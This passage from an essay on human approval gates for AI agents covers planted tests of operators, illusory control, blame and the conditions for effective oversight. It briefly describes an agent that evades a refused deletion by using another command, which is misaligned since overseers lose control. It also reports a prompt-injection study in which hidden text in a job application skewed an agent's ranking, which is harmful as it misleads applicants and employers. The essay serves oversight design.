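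*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that people were often very confident after missing a hidden defect in an agent's work. Seeing the results of the previous round didn't correct their confidence. A visible failure may have made them more careful, but only briefly. People resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task without errors came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator who has just failed a planted test may be alert at the next prompt and then relax.

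A company also cannot rely on operators to report problems. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents they had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a job application changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% said they had noticed something or weren't sure. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack. The share who noticed something rose to 20% with a reminder beside every response, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. These people weren't reviewing individual actions at an approval gate, and the attacks were designed to be hard to see. Even so, a company that counted only the attacks its staff reported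 could miss most of them.

### The costs of planting cases

Planted cases take little time. Reviewing 20 of them in every 1,000 prompts takes 11 minutes, at 33 seconds each, the median time with the consequence screen. If ten of every 1,000 proposals are bad and each one approved wastes 1,000 minutes, the tests would save as much time as they take if they raised the catch rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

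The tests could do more harm by making operators too suspicious. If operators refused one more acceptable action in every 100, the wrong refusals would waste about 99 minutes per 1,000 proposals. The tests would then have to raise the catch rate by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. Each test also adds to the prompts that wear operators out.

Planting cases means deceiving staff for at least a few seconds each time. Airports limit the deception by telling screeners that tests take place, but not when. A company that did the same would still have to decide what happens to operators who do badly. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their results. Buser and colleagues' figures suggest that penalties based on a few dozen tests would partly punish people for bad luck.

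Tests can also lead operators to dismiss real dangers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contained no fake threat image. Similarly, an operator who refuses a real attack and sees no "this was a test" message might conclude that it was a false alarm and approve the action the next time it appears. Airports use covert tests partly to keep screeners expecting real threats. At an approval gate, the software could also send every refused action that wasn't a test to someone else for investigation.

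Operators may learn to recognise the tests. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a study in which 83 screeners examined images from a real airport. In about one in six test images, the false weapon lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to find. This flaw had little effect on the overall results. The researchers estimated that without it, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the test images instead of 11.7%. The choice of bags had a larger effect, as the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers excluded simple, uncluttered bags, where a smuggler would be unlikely to hide a weapon.

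Operators could recognize a planted command as a test if it refers to a branch that doesn't exist or is unrelated to the agent's current task. To avoid this, the tester could build each case from the operator's real session, vary the kind of danger, and stop using cases that nearly everyone catches.

Realistic tests are harder to write for approval gates than for airport baggage screening. A bomb is forbidden in any bag, but whether a deletion is acceptable depends on what the user wanted. Turan's "pragmatic" and "cautious" reviewers disagreed about many of the same actions. Testers need cases with one defensible answer, so they will tend to leave out ambiguous requests such as "clean up old branches". An operator could therefore score well on planted cases and still approve the deletion of a colleague's work.

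## Influence and responsibility after the button is pressed

Planted cases measure whether operators notice bad actions, but noticing one prevents harm only if a refusal changes what the agent does. A prompt can make people feel they are deciding something while giving them very little influence, and some games depend on that feeling.

### Calling for Jason

Critics of Dragon's Lair said it gave players only an illusion of control, because playing it was much like watching a film and responding now and then to keep it going.

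Later games drew similar complaints. An early scene in Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare (2014) is set at a soldier's funeral, where the player sees a prompt to press a button to mourn. Critics said this reduced grief to a button press. Some thought the scene would have been just as moving with no input, or with more freedom to control the character. In Heavy Rain (2010), a father searches a shopping mall for his son Jason. The player can only press X to make him shout "Jason", which has no apparent effect.

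A designer could defend the useless button by saying that a frightened parent would shout whether or not it helped. Players want to feel involved in a story, and a game succeeds if it gives them that feeling. Yoshiaki Hirabayashi, who led work on the cutscenes in Resident Evil 4, said the prompts were there partly to keep players from losing interest.

Elsewhere in Heavy Rain, missing a prompt or choosing one over another can change the story. Any of the four main characters can die, and the ending depends on who survives and what they have found out. In The Walking Dead (2012), taking too long to choose a reply may affect later events, although the effect is usually small.

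A player who overestimates their influence just enjoys the scene more. At an approval gate, the same mistake could convince an operator and their employer that a person is controlling the agent when nobody is.

### Confirming a machine's choice

The sense of agency is the experience of causing events through one's own actions. Psychologists can measure it by asking people directly or by using intentional binding, the tendency to perceive less time between a deliberate action and its result than actually passed. Researchers treat a shorter estimate of that time as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

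Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods with 13 people supervising a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft blocked the route, theirs had to change course. The researchers varied how much of this the autopilot did:

| Who chose the new heading | Who entered it | Who pressed the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | Participant |
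| Autopilot | Participant | Participant |
| Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant |
| Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

With each step that the autopilot took over, people felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre, and their estimates of the delay grew longer. In the version closest to an approval gate, people only pressed the button. They felt more in control than when they just watched, although they had not helped choose the heading. The experiment was small, and the delay estimates differed only when the real delay was 1.5 seconds or more.

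A newer experiment suggests that people take credit for an outcome mainly when they have specified it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) analysed results from 47 people who won or lost points as a ghost moved left or right. People chose the direction with an arrow key in some rounds, while in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. In both cases, a synthetic voice announced the direction before the ghost moved.

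People generally said they had caused the movement when they chose the direction, but not when they pressed the space bar, even if the ghost won points. Intentional binding, however, occurred between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, whichever key people used. People therefore seem to have worked out that they were responsible by thinking about it, without instinctively feeling that they had moved the ghost. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility should encourage them to reflect on what they are doing.

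An "approve" button falls between the arrow key and the space bar, because the operator may know what is about to happen but the agent chose the action. Letting the operator edit the command, for example to exclude remote branches, would make the button more like the arrow key.

### One option left

Approval gates are meant to prevent harm. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how people felt after failing to prevent it. The 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever the participants did.

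People who had only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and it couldn't rescue the drone. Faas and colleagues call this option to reject a pseudo-choice and argue that offering one shouldn't satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

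The people with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine videos, because the AI always left a correct action available. When the software is reliable enough to narrow the options to one, the person has little to add, and a second option that the designer adds to make them feel responsible again might be useless.

### Who gets the blame

An operator may feel little responsibility for an accident and still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it.

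One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they had wrong information, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe.

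In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they needed to lower it. At one point the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which left only the pilots to blame.

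A company could judge an approval gate in the same way. If the prompt appeared and somebody pressed "approve", the company could conclude that the gate worked and that any harm was the fault of the operator named in the log.

Elish also discusses a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigations had been going on for months before the story became public. An operator who approved a deletion is in a weaker position, because the prompt makes it look as though they had a chance to see the problem.

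These cases show that operators can take the blame for a badly designed system, but not how often they do. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) found that people held a human less responsible for a decision when AI was more involved in it. In the experiment, 300 people each read one of three versions of a story about a legal decision. On a seven-point scale, they rated the human's responsibility at 5.56 when AI was barely involved, 4.44 when it was moderately involved and 3.87 when it was heavily involved. But the stories described how much authority the human had. People who read about a real accident often don't know that, and a log entry reading "approved" doesn't record it.

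### When an approval is real oversight

Whether the operator deserves the blame depends on what they could have known and done. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it.
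- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it out, which requires being alert enough to do so.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

They argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. An operator who doesn't meet all three isn't responsible in this sense, whatever their job description. Several people can share responsibility, including those who design or deploy the system.

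At a gate, these conditions mean that the approver has enough information, time and competence to judge the action, has the authority to refuse it, and can change the outcome by refusing. The information must also be independent of the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person can see into the loop independently. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise calls for "an independent basis for judgment", along with a "stopping effect".

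Consider two hypothetical gates for the agent that wants to delete six remote branches:

| Condition | Gate that meets it | Gate that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The user's request, the branch names and owners, and the server's own record of any work that exists nowhere else | The text of the delete command |
| Time | No limit, and the agent does other work while it waits | 20 seconds, with requests from 30 other agents in the queue |
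| Competence | The operator works on the project | The operator has never seen the project |
| Authority to refuse | One click, with no penalty | A written report for every refusal, which also counts against a productivity target |
| Effect of refusal | The server blocks the deletion, whichever command the agent uses | The agent can delete the same branches with another command |

Both operators see the same two buttons, and both gates could produce the same log entry. But only the operator at the first gate has a realistic chance of preventing a mistake. At the second, even an operator who spotted the word "remote" would have to write a report to refuse, and the agent could get around the refusal.

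The written report may make operators more careful. Sterz and colleagues note that having to explain a decision can make people more attentive, but can also discourage them from overriding the system if only overrides require an explanation. A fairer rule would require reasons for a sample of both approvals and refusals.

The earlier calculation of when a prompt is worth the time it takes assumed that refusing always prevents the loss. If a refusal prevents it with probability s, the expected saving becomes p × c × s × L. In the branch deletion example, a fresh operator's prompt saved 1.7 minutes on average and took about 0.7. If the agent bypassed two out of three refusals, the prompt would save less than 0.6 minutes and no longer be worthwhile, even though the operator was just as good at spotting mistakes.

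Meeting all five conditions makes oversight possible, but the operator may still be tired or bored, so the company has to measure the catch rate. It also needs someone who can change the gate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or stops individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look at many cases and redesign the system. If ten operators approve the same kind of bad deletion, the problem is probably the prompt, and they can't fix it by pressing "reject". Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

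### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include certain systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under the rule, but one that tidies a programmer's code branches probably wouldn't.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. These provisions cover much of the information and power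 an operator needs.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company could warn its operators about automation bias and still give them 20 seconds per prompt. In Li and colleagues' experiment, few people noticed anything unusual after a general warning, which is another reason to doubt that warnings alone are enough.

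*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers how the article applies to agents. For irreversible actions, it calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact steps, ways to undo actions where possible, and limits that the company using the agent can adjust. It also recommends that the software track which steps depend on the one awaiting approval, so that the agent can continue with the rest. For example, the agent could delete the local branches while the request about the remote ones is pending. Companies would then be under less pressure to weaken the gate to avoid delays.

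None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

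### An explicit, recorded decision

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including some from the main AI companies. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compare the approval systems of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and LangChain. They find that in all three, agents pause before consequential actions, give a person structured information, and resume "only on the basis of an explicit, recorded decision".

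"Explicit" rules out treating silence as approval, so a gate that let the action run when time expired would not comply. But an operator who clicks "approve" without reading has also made an explicit, recorded decision. The consensus acknowledges this weakness when discussing approval fatigue, and recommends concentrating human decisions on actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. It also says people must be able to stop an agent through controls the agent can't tamper with.

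The consensus is to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Approvals are poor evidence of reliability if nobody read the prompts, so a company would need to check the results of the agent's actions before giving it more freedom.

### The value of a routine approval

One argument for even routine approvals is that they create a record and give a person the chance to stop the agent. People do sometimes take that chance. Anthropic's testers still refused about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, and a pause also helps users who have changed their minds. A stop button offers a similar chance without a prompt for every action, and people use it. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. However, a pause before irreversible actions is still worthwhile,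 because a stop button can't help once the agent has deleted the only copy of a colleague's work.

Software can log an agent's actions whether or not anyone approves them, so an approval adds only a name and a time to the record. Investigators then know whom to ask, but the record can also suggest that the operator reviewed the action when the prompt only checked that someone was present. To be fair to the operator, the log should include the prompt exactly as it appeared, the time allowed, the time taken and what a refusal would have done. An investigator could then see, for example, that the operator was shown only a command and had 20 seconds to respond.

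A routine approval does harm if it leads a company to drop better safeguards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an analysis by the legal scholar Fink, who warns that overseers can become a "liability sponge" for failures they can't realistically prevent, and that more human oversight may come at the expense of other protections. Suppose a backup lets a company recover 90% of the branches its agent deletes by mistake. If the company drops the backup because an operator approves every deletion, and the operator catches 5% of the mistakes, the share of mistakes that cause a permanent loss rises from 10% to 95%.
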